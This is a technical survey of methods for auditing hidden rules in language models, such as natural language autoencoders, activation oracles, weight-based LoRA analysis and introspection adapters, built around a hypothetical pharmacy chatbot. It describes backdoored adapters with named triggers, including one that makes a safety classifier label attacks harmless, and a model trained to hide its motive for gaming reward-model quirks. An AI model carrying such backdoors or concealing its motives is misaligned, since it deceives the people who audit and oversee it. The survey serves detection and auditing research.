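Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, and nobody has a list of correct answers about what a model's activations mean. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the problem by training two models together. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of one word of a fixed prompt and writes a description of a few short passages. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces an activation ĥ. Training tries to make the two activations match by minimising

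E‖h − ĥ‖²

where E is the average over many activations and descriptions. The team scales every activation to length 1 first, so this method also ignores how long a vector is.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training favours those that lead to better reconstructions. The reconstruction objective doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. The descriptions are readable mostly because, before the joint training, both models learn from summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 describes a text and what a language model reading it might be "thinking about". During joint training, a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting away from the style of those summaries.

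The team reports the fraction of variance explained:

1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The summaries alone gave 0.3 to 0.4. Full training on three Claude models gave 0.6 to 0.8, so even the best descriptions left about a fifth of the variation unexplained.

To test NLAs in an audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. It had learned from training documents about an invented research paper that the automated scorers used in AI training have odd preferences, such as liking chocolate in recipes. It had also learned to satisfy those preferences while hiding the reason. Another language model, acting as the auditor, had to find the common cause of the odd behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary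 for general readers, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and no access to the training data. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for reading the model's internals.

The NLA helped the auditor connect the quirks to a common cause but did not significantly increase the number of quirks the auditor found. For a safety rule, an NLA would therefore help more with explaining why the chatbot refuses than with finding what it refuses. The choice of layer also mattered. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, while NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned individual quirks but never their common cause. An auditor looking for an unknown rule cannot tell in advance which layer to read.

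NLA descriptions also contain many false statements. When the inspected model was completing a rhyme about a carrot and a rabbit, the description quoted a line about "wearing my white jacket" that appeared nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across neighbouring tokens. More training did not reduce the rate of false claims. Anthropic therefore reads the descriptions for themes and tries to confirm findings by other methods. That approach is hard to apply to the pharmacy's rule, because the theme is medicine and the auditor needs to know whether the ban covers only doses.

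### Steering vectors and differences as input

The auditor can give a verbalizer the chatbot's activations with the rule on, but those also encode the rest of the conversation. To isolate what the rule adds, the auditor should be able to subtract the base model's activations on the same prompt. If the pharmacy's steering vector v acts only at layer 15 with strength α, and h is the base model's activation there, the difference at that layer is (h + αv) − h = αv. At later layers, the difference also includes what the model has computed from v.

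Verbalizers, like sparse autoencoders, are trained on ordinary activations. They may misread the difference between two activations, because subtracting one from the other removes the constant part that ordinary activations share. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested whether natural language autoencoders (NLAs) handle differences better, using the released NLAs for four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

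The first test used word analogies. If "man" is to "king" as "woman" is to "queen", then h(king) + h(woman) − h(man) should produce a description that includes "queen". The descriptions included the right word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never included the subtracted word. This is encouraging, but the task is easier than reading a steering vector. Adding two activations and subtracting one leaves one copy of the constant part, so the result still resembles an ordinary activation. A steering vector computed as a plain difference between activations lacks the constant part because the subtraction cancels it.

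The harder test used the Taboo game. For each of 20 secret words per model, the team subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on neutral prompts, such as a request for a bedtime story. For most of the fine-tuned models, the descriptions named the secret word at some token positions. They worked best at positions before the user's message, in the system prompt and the chat-formatting tokens. Later tokens don't affect earlier activations, so the differences at these positions are the same whatever the user asks. If the pharmacy's rule is always on, an auditor might find traces of it there before a customer types anything. A conditional rule, such as one applied with CAST, would leave no trace there until a prompt triggered it.

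Positions that revealed the secret word tended not to reveal that the model was hiding something, and vice versa. Blasi Núñez and colleagues suggest that one idea displaces the other in a short description. Descriptions of the pharmacy's rule might likewise mention medicine at one token and refusing at another, so the auditor would have to guess that the two are connected. Some words also appeared regardless of the secret. "Book" appeared in descriptions of all the fine-tuned models, so it was weak evidence of the secret in the model that was hiding "book".

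Another test used three versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, each trained to give one kind of bad advice. An auditing agent received descriptions of the activation differences and tried to work out what the training had changed. A judge graded its conclusions from 1 to 5, where 2 means roughly that the agent identified the subject. The table compares the NLA with an activation oracle and the Activation Difference Lens, which needs no training and combines Patchscopes, steering and a readout of likely next words. The last column shows the agent's grades when it could only send up to five prompts to the original and trained models.

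| Trained behaviour | Difference Lens | Oracle | NLA | Prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Risky extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The verbalizers did better than the prompts, but five prompts is a very small behavioural test. The NLA's descriptions usually began with the style of the text, such as "blog-style article tone", and mentioned the subject only in passing. The agent mistook the repeated remarks about style for the main finding.

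Blasi Núñez and colleagues then trained two of the NLAs further, adding a bonus whenever a description of a difference named the right word. On seven secret words kept out of training, the share of Qwen's descriptions that named the secret rose from 9.2% to 35.8%. For Gemma 3 12B, it rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%. Qwen's descriptions also became less likely to mention concealment; the bonus did not reward such mentions. An auditor could adapt a verbalizer to safety rules in the same way, but would first need a collection of rules with known contents.

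An NLA made for a base model usually still works after light fine-tuning. But one failed completely on Qwen 2.5 Coder, which had been heavily retrained on code, and another lost much of its accuracy on the Taboo versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Blasi Núñez and colleagues recommend measuring how far fine-tuning has moved the activations before trusting an NLA made for the base model.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested steering vectors less directly. They added vectors for 58 concepts at layer 12 of Qwen3 8B and had the NLA describe the steered model's activations. The NLA named the concept more reliably from layer 12 or 18 than from layer 24, where it had been trained. The vectors represented topics, and a vector that makes a model refuse may be harder to recognise.

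### What a good reconstruction proves

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that accurately reconstructing an activation from its description alone is much weaker evidence for the description than it seems. The description only has to identify the right activation, which it can do even if it is wrong about what the activation does.

The example description has two parts: a list of words that set the activation off, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and a stated purpose, to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the word list alone. Someone could then delete the purpose, or replace it with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would change only as much as the edit changed the reconstruction. In the pharmacy case, "a customer asks about a dose,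 and the model declines because of a ban" might score the same as "a customer asks about a dose, and the model declines because the product is out of stock".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had some evidence that the score responds to truth. Deleting a true claim from a description hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim on a related subject also hurt more than deleting one on an unrelated subject. Šekrst and Geld take this to mean that the score rises with closeness to the subject, and that true claims raise it more because they are usually the closest. They also note that every deleted claim was about the input text, not about what the model was doing with it.

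Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested how edits to the descriptions affected the model's behaviour. In one experiment, the system prompt promised a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Claude Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. The model then gave odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that this links the described state to the model's choice, but the evidence comes from changing the model and observing it, and the reconstruction score adds nothing to that evidence. They recommend the same kind of test for any claim about what an activation does, and want NLA reports to list untested claims separately as hypotheses.

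Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested a related argument on one released NLA for a Qwen 2.5 7B model. A description counted as better if the NLA's reconstructor used it to produce an activation closer to the real one. Descriptions of the right activation beat descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Another language model then rewrote descriptions to make one claim false, for instance by changing "trademark" to "copyright". The original beat the altered version only 60.2% of the time.

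With 35 conversations and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, that result is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected by chance. The test should have favoured the NLA, because it used the NLA's own reconstructor to compare each description with the real activation, which a human reader never sees. However, Denamganaï assumed that the verbalizer's original description was true, and NLA descriptions often contain errors, so some comparisons may have set one false claim against another. The altered claims also concerned only the content of the conversation. Paraphrasing a description barely affected the reconstruction, so the verbalizer and reconstructor were not relying on a private code.

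Denamganaï's explanation is that two descriptions that differ by one word are almost the same text, so the reconstructor turns them into almost the same activation. The reconstructor is never trained to tell a true description from a nearly identical false one, and Denamganaï suggests adding that task to the training.

Bazzani and Mossing also changed NLA training in ways that bear on the dispute, although they do not cite these critics. Their verbalizer reads 28 layers at once, along with a summary of activations from earlier tokens. For the last 50 of 550 training rounds, a language model judge also rewards specific claims that match the text and penalises false ones. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate but less likely to name a concept added by steering, which is a drawback for an auditor trying to read a steering vector. The reward excludes claims about the model's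 inner state because the judge can't check them, so it doesn't answer Šekrst and Geld's main objection.

Other results in the same work support the critics. Scores for naming the method behind a maths answer, or the period in which a book was written, improved early in training and later fell, while the reconstructions kept getting better. Another test measured explanation in the critics' sense. Qwen3 8B answered a series of multiple-choice questions in which a mark pointed to the right option every time except the last, when it pointed to a wrong one. A judge read the NLA's description and estimated whether the mark had caused the model's mistake. The score stopped improving after the first 100 training rounds, and the new training methods didn't raise it. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may hold little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. An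 auditor would need that information to tell whether the chatbot would have answered if the customer had named a different brand.

### Vague answers and confidence

A verbalizer can avoid errors by giving vague descriptions, as happened when Bazzani and Mossing penalised false claims throughout training. For example, one text announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA wrongly placed it at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago, while the penalised one described an academic event in a "likely university setting". Bazzani and Mossing therefore applied the penalty only at the end of training.

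Activation oracles have the same weakness. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) cites a test by Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda in which about half of an oracle's free-text answers on safety tasks were too generic to check. In the paper's own experiments with the Taboo game, nearly all the wrong answers named none of the 20 possible secret words. The oracles instead wrote "secret", "password" or "yes", often copying a word from the question.

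Torrielli and colleagues compared several measures of confidence to see whether an auditor could tell right answers from wrong ones. They tested four oracles, with 6,000 samples for each. One measure was a number from 0 to 100 that the oracle wrote after its answer. Another was how often the most common answer came up when they asked the same question 20 times. A third, forced choice, calculates the probability the oracle assigns to each of the 20 candidate words and picks the most probable. The last three columns of the table give the chance that a correct answer received higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

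| Oracle | Correct, free text | Correct, forced choice | Written number | Repeated answers | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The written confidence score was useless. The Gemma 2 oracle gave 100 for almost every answer, right or wrong. Forced choice worked best on all four oracles and often found the secret word when the free-text answer was generic.

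The pharmacy's auditor could use forced choice with a list of possible bans, such as doses, side effects, prices and all medical advice. The method always picks something from the list, so it would return a confident-looking answer even if the real rule wasn't there. The auditor would also have to keep the candidates about equally long, because the method multiplies the probabilities of an answer's tokens, which favors shorter answers. For a hidden exception, the auditor usually has no list, so repeated sampling is better because it at least shows which answers to investigate first.

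*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) found that a verbalizer can also have blind spots for particular concepts. A subject may therefore be present in the activations even if the verbalizer never mentions it.

### What a verbalizer could establish about the dosage ban

Suppose the auditor has the pharmacy's steering vector, the base model and a verbalizer made for that model. The auditor runs the same customer questions with the vector on and off, saves activations at several layers and tokens, and uses the verbalizer to describe each one. Descriptions for a question about ibuprofen will mention medicine whether or not there is a rule, so only the differences between the two sets are informative. Repeating this with an unrelated vector would show which words the verbalizer tends to produce for any steered model.

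If descriptions of medicines and of declining to answer appear often with the vector on, but rarely in the other two sets, the auditor has fair evidence that the vector is connected with refusing medical questions. This would be useful when the file has no documentation or has a misleading label, such as "friendlier tone".

The descriptions could not show whether the ban covers only doses or all advice about medicines. Those two rules differ by a few words, and Denamganaï's reconstructor could barely detect a change of that size. The auditor would learn more by asking the chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe with alcohol. The descriptions also could not show how reliably the chatbot refuses, because both kinds of verbalizer discard the length of the vectors they read.

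A hidden exception for one manufacturer's painkiller would be even harder to detect. The activations may contain nothing about the exception unless the customer's question names the manufacturer, and then the name may appear in the description only because the customer typed it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that a model may be unable to put a planted trigger into words. If the manufacturer's name kept appearing in descriptions of questions that never mentioned it, the auditor would have good reason to ask the chatbot for that painkiller's dose, but would still have to test for exceptions by other means if the name never appeared.

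## What can be read from LoRA weights alone

A verbalizer works on activations, so someone first has to choose questions and run the chatbot on them. If the pharmacy has stored its ban as a LoRA adapter, any hidden exception is in the adapter's weights whether or not a customer types the manufacturer's name. Several groups have therefore tried to read adapters directly from their weights.

### Why the two stored matrices mislead

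The model uses only the product of an adapter's two stored matrices, B and A, and many different pairs have the same product. If the rank is r and R is any invertible r by r matrix, then

BA = (BR)(R⁻¹A)

because R and R⁻¹ cancel.

At rank one, B is a single column and A is a single row. Multiplying the column (2, 4) by the row (1, 3) gives a matrix with rows (2, 6) and (4, 12). Doubling the column and halving the row gives (4, 8) and (0.5, 1.5), whose product is the same matrix. Files storing these two pairs would contain different numbers but change the model in the same way.

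At rank one the column at least keeps its direction, apart from a possible change of sign. At higher ranks even that can change. With columns b₁ and b₂ and rows a₁ and a₂,

b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ = (b₁ + b₂)a₁ + b₂(a₂ − a₁)

An auditor might notice that b₁ points along the refusal direction, but another file for the same rule could contain b₁ + b₂ instead of b₁ and have no column that resembles the refusal direction.

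The auditor should therefore compare the products BA. If all of them match, and the scaling factor and base model are also the same, the two adapters enforce the same rule on every input. A near match does not guarantee this, because a small change to a steering vector can have a large effect.

### Input directions and output directions

Singular value decomposition (SVD) gives the product a standard form. It rewrites the update ΔW = BA as a sum of at most r simple pieces:

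ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each piece has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ, called a singular value. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. For an activation h, each piece multiplies the component of h along v by σ and adds that much of u to the output. Roughly, the input directions determine when the adapter acts and the output directions determine what it adds.

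Both pairs in the rank-one example give v ≈ (0.32, 0.95), u ≈ (0.45, 0.89) and σ ≈ 14.1. The activation (3, −1) is perpendicular to v, so the adapter adds nothing to it. The form is unique, except that u and v can change sign together and pieces of equal strength can mix.

There is no mathematical reason for a piece to correspond to an idea, so the auditor may be unable to find one piece whose input direction responds to dosage questions and whose output direction leads to a refusal. An adapter of rank 8 on seven matrices in each of 36 layers has 2,016 pieces, and the ban could be spread over hundreds of them.

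Researchers usually find out what an input direction responds to by running text through the model. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained a rank-one adapter that gave Qwen 2.5 32B 73% to 90% of the reasoning performance of a fully retrained model. They found that the adapter's activations were as interpretable as those of units in the model's MLP layers, and that the adapter activated for behaviours specific to reasoning. If a safety rule fitted into a rank-one adapter, its activations might be similarly interpretable, but auditors would need to run text through the model to obtain them.

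### W2T

Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, trained a network to predict an adapter's properties from its weights. To remove the ambiguity, they first convert every adapter to its SVD form, using a shortcut that never builds the full matrix ΔW:

1. Write B = Q_B T_B and Aᵀ = Q_A T_A, where the columns of each Q have length 1 and are at right angles, and each T is a small r by r matrix. This is called QR decomposition.
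2. Multiply the small matrices to get M = T_B T_Aᵀ, and apply SVD to M.
3. Multiply the directions found for M by Q_B and Q_A to get the output and input directions of ΔW. The singular values are the same.
4. Fix the signs and the order by a set convention.

The shortcut was 93 times faster than applying SVD to ΔW. The network then computes a token from the u, v and σ of each piece. One transformer, the type of network used in language models, combines the tokens within each matrix. Another combines the matrices, labeled by layer and type, into a single vector for the whole adapter.

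None of the tests involved refusals. In the attribute test, the network had to identify attributes of the data each adapter was trained on. The language adapters, for Llama 3.2 3B, were trained on texts that expressed particular emotions, and the image adapters on photographs of faces or birds. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that an adapter with an attribute scores higher than one without it, so guessing would score 50%. GLNet is an earlier network that handles the ambiguity through its design.

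| Adapters trained on | Best network given raw B and A | GLNet | W2T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts with emotions | 51.8% | 47.8% | 61.3% |
| Faces | 60.7% | 89.5% | 89.6% |
| Birds | 50.4% | 69.8% | 73.7% |

Removing the ambiguity matters. When Han and colleagues gave W2T the raw matrices instead, its results on the face adapters fell close to the raw-matrix networks' results. But the 61.3% score for the language adapters, the kind closest to the pharmacy's, is not far above guessing.

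W2T was much better at estimating quality. It predicted the accuracy of adapters trained on easy science questions to within 0.32 percentage points on average. Han and colleagues reused the same network, without further training, to find adapters for the same task in a mixed collection. It averaged 65.7 on a ranking score where 100 is perfect, compared with 35.7 for comparing the raw numbers. It scored 99.1 on harder science questions, which closely resemble its training task, but only 25.0 on grade-school maths, where comparing the raw numbers scored 33.4.

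An auditor with a library of documented adapters could use such a tool to find the ones most like the pharmacy's. If the closest matches all refuse medical questions, that is a useful lead, but it wouldn't settle whether the pharmacy's adapter also refuses questions about sunscreen.

### Detecting planted behaviour

Security researchers ask a narrower question: does the adapter contain a backdoor, a hidden exception that someone planted on purpose? Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, answer it with 20 numbers. They expected a simple link from a trigger to a response to dominate the update, leaving one piece much stronger than the others. For each of the four attention matrices in layer 21, they compute:

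- the largest singular value;
- the overall size of the update (its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries);
- the largest singular value as a share of the total;
- the entropy of those shares, which is low when a few pieces dominate;
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few are extreme.

A simple classifier turns the 20 numbers into a probability that the adapter is poisoned. The researchers trained one classifier for each of three base models (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B), using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters per model. The clean adapters had learned ordinary tasks such as maths, coding and answering questions. The poisoned ones had learned to react to the rare token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:", which the researchers planted in 1%, 3% or 5% of the training examples.

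The classifiers made no mistakes on 50 new clean and 50 new poisoned adapters per model. But detecting all 50 poisoned adapters is compatible with a true miss rate of about 6%, even for adapters made in the same way. The new adapters also had the same triggers, poisoning rates and types of task as the training set. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, and note that an attacker who did could spread the change over more pieces.

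This detector could plausibly flag the pharmacy's adapter because of the dosage ban itself, whether or not the ban has an exception. Even a legitimate ban is a narrow link from one kind of question to one kind of answer, and none of the clean adapters had learned a refusal rule.

In one follow-up on Llama, the team converted the strongest output direction of one matrix into a ranked list of words. They recorded the position of the first word from the "HACK" family, the planted response, or 21 if none appeared in the top 20. The average position was 21.0 for clean adapters, 20.4 at 1% poisoning, 9.6 at 3% and 4.8 at 5%. Stronger poisoning made the response readable, but this test did not look for the trigger. An exception that lets the chatbot give ordinary dosage answers would have no such distinctive word.

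Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, found a different sign of poisoning in adapters that made Qwen 2.5 1.5B label user prompts as attacks or harmless. The poisoned adapters had been trained on 15 to 24 extra examples that taught the model to call an attack harmless if it began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". Lelle measured the size of the update to each of 196 matrices, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions, and calculated the standard deviation of these sizes. It was higher in all 30 poisoned adapters than in any of the four clean ones.

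That separation is very unlikely to be chance, but the detector's threshold is unreliable because it is the highest of the four clean values. A fifth clean adapter trained the same way would have a one in five chance of exceeding it. All 34 adapters had also learned the same task from nearly the same data. An auditor who receives one adapter from the pharmacy has no matching clean adapters to compare it with.

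The same statistic did much worse on other base models.

| Base model | Clean and poisoned adapters | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4 and 30 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 and 19 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3 and 3 | 0.56 |

On the 7B model, the random seed used in training affected the statistic more than the poisoning did, and none of the 19 weight statistics that Lelle tried exceeded 0.70. On Llama, four other statistics perfectly separated the poisoned adapters from the clean ones, but with only three of each, a meaningless statistic would do that by chance one time in ten. Rank matters too, since on Qwen 1.5B the threshold set at rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean one of rank 32.

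The two studies also found different signs of poisoning. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the overall size of the update was the weakest of their five measures, while the share held by the largest singular value was among the stronger ones. In Lelle's adapters, size worked best and measures of concentration performed close to chance. Differences between the experiments, including the planted response and the matrices trained, could explain this. Lelle traced the backdoor mainly to MLP matrices in the middle and later layers, which the 20-number signature does not cover.

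A third study comes closer to safety training. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) made 38 adapters for Llama 3.2 3B. Some were trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one answer of a pair. The labels were swapped so that the model learned to prefer harmful answers. Others were trained the same way to prefer unhelpful answers. A classifier that used singular values and output directions separated the two groups perfectly. But the test included only five adapters, and those within a group differed mainly in how long they had trained on the same kind of data. The classifier may have picked up differences in the training data rather than in the training objective.

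Paul then took a classifier trained on healthy and DPO adapters and tested it on a new kind, made by converting steering vectors into low-rank matrices. The classifier rated each new adapter healthier than every DPO adapter, although the new ones had destroyed the model's ability to write coherent text. Paul concludes that such a monitor is reliable only for adapters made by the method it was trained on. Lelle's results on other models and ranks support the same caution, so an auditor shouldn't clear an adapter because of a clean score unless the detector was calibrated on adapters made the same way as the pharmacy's.

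### Undisclosed concepts in image adapters

In October 2026, a method for image generators got closer to recovering what an adapter contains. People share adapters that teach these models to draw a particular person, character or style, and the uploader may not disclose which. Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, look for a prompt that reveals the concept:

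1. Take the two strongest input directions of each adapted matrix that receives encoded text.
2. Score words and phrases by how closely their encodings line up with those directions. Combine and alter the best ones over 100 rounds to build a shortlist of prompts.
3. Generate images from the shortlisted prompts with and without the adapter. Choose a prompt whose images are consistent, resemble those from the other prompts, and differ from the base model's.

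The search in step 2 runs the text encoder but generates no images. Step 3 runs the whole model, so the method does not rely on weights alone.

For an adapter trained on Brad Pitt, the chosen prompt contained "braddepitt", and for one trained on the video game character Chun-Li, it contained "chunligirl". Qiu and colleagues measured how far the resulting images were from reference images of the concept, so lower scores are better. Their method averaged 0.114, while the best other method without hints averaged 0.383. PEZ, the prompt search that Patel and colleagues had tried on soft prompts, scored 0.183 even with pictures of the concept.

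Most of the useful information came from the strongest input directions. Replacing them with random directions raised the distance to 0.334, and using the weakest ones raised it to 0.398. Skipping step 3 raised it only to 0.130.

The method also worked fairly well when the adapter's creator tried to hide the concept. When the creator trained the adapter with a meaningless string instead of a name, the average distance rose from 0.129 to 0.252, still below the researchers' threshold of 0.3 for a match. In another test, the creator flattened the singular values during training so that no direction stood out. The method missed only 4% of the adapters that still drew their concept.

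Applying the idea to the dosage ban would take more work. In these image models, the encoded prompt goes straight into many of the adapted matrices, so words are easy to compare with input directions. In a language model, most matrices receive activations that already mix information from the whole conversation. The auditor could run the base model on thousands of customer questions and rank them by how strongly their activations line up with the adapter's input directions, which might show which questions to test first. But a strong response wouldn't prove that the model refuses the question, because an adapter trained on both refusals and normal answers may respond strongly to either.

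The method also looks for one dominant concept, so it could miss an exception for one manufacturer's painkiller, which would be a minor part of the ban. Qiu and colleagues warn that failing to find a revealing prompt is not evidence that an adapter is harmless.

### Identifying an adapter and stating its rule

A method can identify an adapter almost perfectly and still recover little of what it does. Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) measured both on the same Qwen3 8B adapters in *From LoRA to Language*. They tried to recover skill documents, which are written instructions for a type of task, from the adapters' weights. A separate network had converted each document into an adapter designed to store its text, which should make the text easier to recover than a ban learned from example refusals.

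A trained network given only the LoRA weights picked the right document out of 237 candidates for all 37 test skills. The researchers also extracted keywords by subtracting what the adapters had in common and converting the remaining output directions into words. Of each adapter's top 40 words, 73% appeared in its own document and 11% in the other test documents.

The instructions were much harder to recover. A model that wrote documents from keywords and retrieved lines stated 22.3% of the original's key instructions with the right adapter and 1.6% with the wrong one. Another model, which received the weights through a learned soft prompt, scored 22.7% with the right adapter and 22.5% with the wrong one, so its documents were educated guesses that barely depended on the adapter. The researchers estimated that the weights contributed about one bit of information per 1,000 tokens of text.

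One bit is enough to answer a yes/no question such as "Is this adapter poisoned?" Naming one of the 11,000 skills in the training set takes about 13.4 bits. Specifying a forbidden set can take up to 100 bits even for only 100 customer questions, because there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of refusals and answers. Sensible rules are a small fraction of those combinations, but they include both a ban on doses and the same ban with one exception.

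Swadha and colleagues also planted arbitrary rules in adapters that play a text-based household game. One rule was to type "inventory" just before the winning move. When the researchers converted the output directions of the adapter's weights into words, the rule's words ranked first, but they also ranked first for an adapter without the rule. The researchers could distinguish the rule only from the activations of the running model.

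Weights can reveal more than the one-bit result shows. *LoRAcles* (De Schamphelaere, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to take adapter weights as input and answer questions about them. The adapters used for this were trained on small sets of documents, which also supply questions with known answers. The resulting models achieved the best results so far on AuditBench, a collection of models with hidden behaviours. The model card for one version, *LoRAcle*, reports a test on 181 fine-tuned models kept out of training. The average loss per answer token was 1.80 with the right weights, 2.49 with random input and 2.68 with another model's weights. On average, the right weights made each correct token about twice as probable as random input did (e⁰·⁶⁹ ≈ 2). This shows that the model uses information specific to each adapter, but not how often its claims about an adapter are true.

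A method's output describes what an adapter forbids only if a reader can use it to predict which new questions the chatbot will refuse. The label "refuses medical questions" lets a reader predict that the chatbot will refuse a customer who asks for a dose, but not how it will respond to borderline questions.

The adapter's weights don't fully determine those refusals, because the weights' effect depends on the base model, so the auditor has to run the two together. Swadha and colleagues recovered much more of the stored documents that way.

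## Making an adapted model report what it has learned

Once the pharmacy's LoRA adapter is running on its base model, the auditor can ask the chatbot what it refuses to discuss, but answers to such questions are usually poor. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, asked 100 adapted copies of Qwen3 4B "What topic were you trained on?" Although the copies had learned their trained behaviours, their answers averaged only 1.21 on a scale from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (nearly identical to the truth).

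Several groups have therefore trained a second LoRA adapter, a reporter, whose only job is to make an adapted model describe its own change.

### Training one reporter on many adapters

The researchers start with a base model M and make many adapters Δ₁ … Δₙ. They know what each adapter does because they chose its behaviour. For each one they write a question qᵢ and the true answer yᵢ, then train the reporter A to minimise

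L(A) = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ log P(yᵢ,ₜ | qᵢ, yᵢ,<ₜ ; M ⊕ Δᵢ ⊕ A)

Here ⊕ means adding an adapter to the model, yᵢ,ₜ is token t of the answer, and yᵢ,<ₜ is the tokens before it. Training changes only A. If the question is always the same, memorising one answer won't reduce the error much, because the right answer depends on which Δᵢ is running. The hope is that A learns a general way to describe an adapter's effects, which also works for adapters it wasn't trained on.

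Both adapters add to the weights, so each matrix becomes W + ΔW + ΔW_A and the order makes no difference. The adapter being audited is part of the model that writes the report, whereas LoRAcles gives an adapter's weights to another model as input. The rule therefore stays in force and, as with a soft prompt, may affect the answer. Goel and colleagues also note that the reporter may interfere with the adapter it is meant to describe.

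### Diff Interpretation Tuning

Goel and colleagues call their version Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT). They made 4,760 adapters, each of which led the model to bring one topic, such as basketball or the Roman Senate, into its answers, but only if the prompt began with "Your SEP code is" and a number whose first three digits were right. When the code was wrong or missing, training penalised any departure from the base model's answers. None of the adapters concerned refusal, but like a hidden exception, they do nothing unusual until a rare condition occurs.

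The researchers trained the reporter on 4,660 adapters and tested it on the other 100. The table gives the average scores for Qwen3 4B. In every row except the last, a separate language model guessed the topic from the answers.

| Method | Trigger included | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the topic | no | 1.21 |
| Ask 20 ordinary questions | no | 1.38 |
| Ask 20 ordinary questions | yes | 4.73 |
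| DIT reporter | no | 4.76 |

The reporter did as well as a questioner who already knew the trigger. It scored 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible character, a kind of trigger not included in its training, and at least 4.54 on adapters of every rank up to 64. The score fell to 2.75 when fine-tuning had changed all of Qwen3 4B's weights, but a reporter for Gemma 3 4B scored 4.58 on the same test.

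Goel and colleagues trained another DIT reporter on the same adapters to name the trigger, a three-digit code, instead of the topic. It got none of the 100 right on any of five base models. Their tentative explanation is that a model can reveal a behaviour by producing a version of it, while naming the trigger requires working backwards from a detector to the input it detects. They compare this to a program that stores only a scrambled form of a password. If the same holds for safety rules, the pharmacy's auditor might learn that the chatbot sometimes gives doses but not which manufacturer's name triggers them.

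A reporter trained on one kind of change also failed on another. The team trained a second set of adapters, each on 100 invented stories about one news event, and a reporter that recovered the headlines with an average score of 4.22. Each of the two reporters scored about 1.2 on the other's adapters. Even on its own task, a headline reporter could produce a confident but wrong report. In one case, the real headline was about a coalition getting armed officers removed from schools, but the report mentioned school uniforms instead.

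To use DIT, the pharmacy's auditor would therefore need a collection of adapters that hold known bans. Training them takes little computing power, at least for a small model. Each topic adapter for Qwen3 4B took 29 seconds and less than two cents to train, and a reporter trained on only 582 of them averaged 4.49. It is harder to think of bans varied enough to resemble the ones nobody expects.

### Introspection Adapters

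*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the same loss with a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers made a more varied collection of 682 adapted models in eight categories. Some had a constant quirk, some behaved oddly only after a trigger, and some played a harmful or harmless role.

They also added a second stage of training to discourage invented reports. They held back a tenth of the behaviours, collected the reporter's descriptions of them, and had a language model score the descriptions from 1 to 10. They then used DPO to train the reporter to favour descriptions that scored at least 7 over ones that scored at least two points lower.

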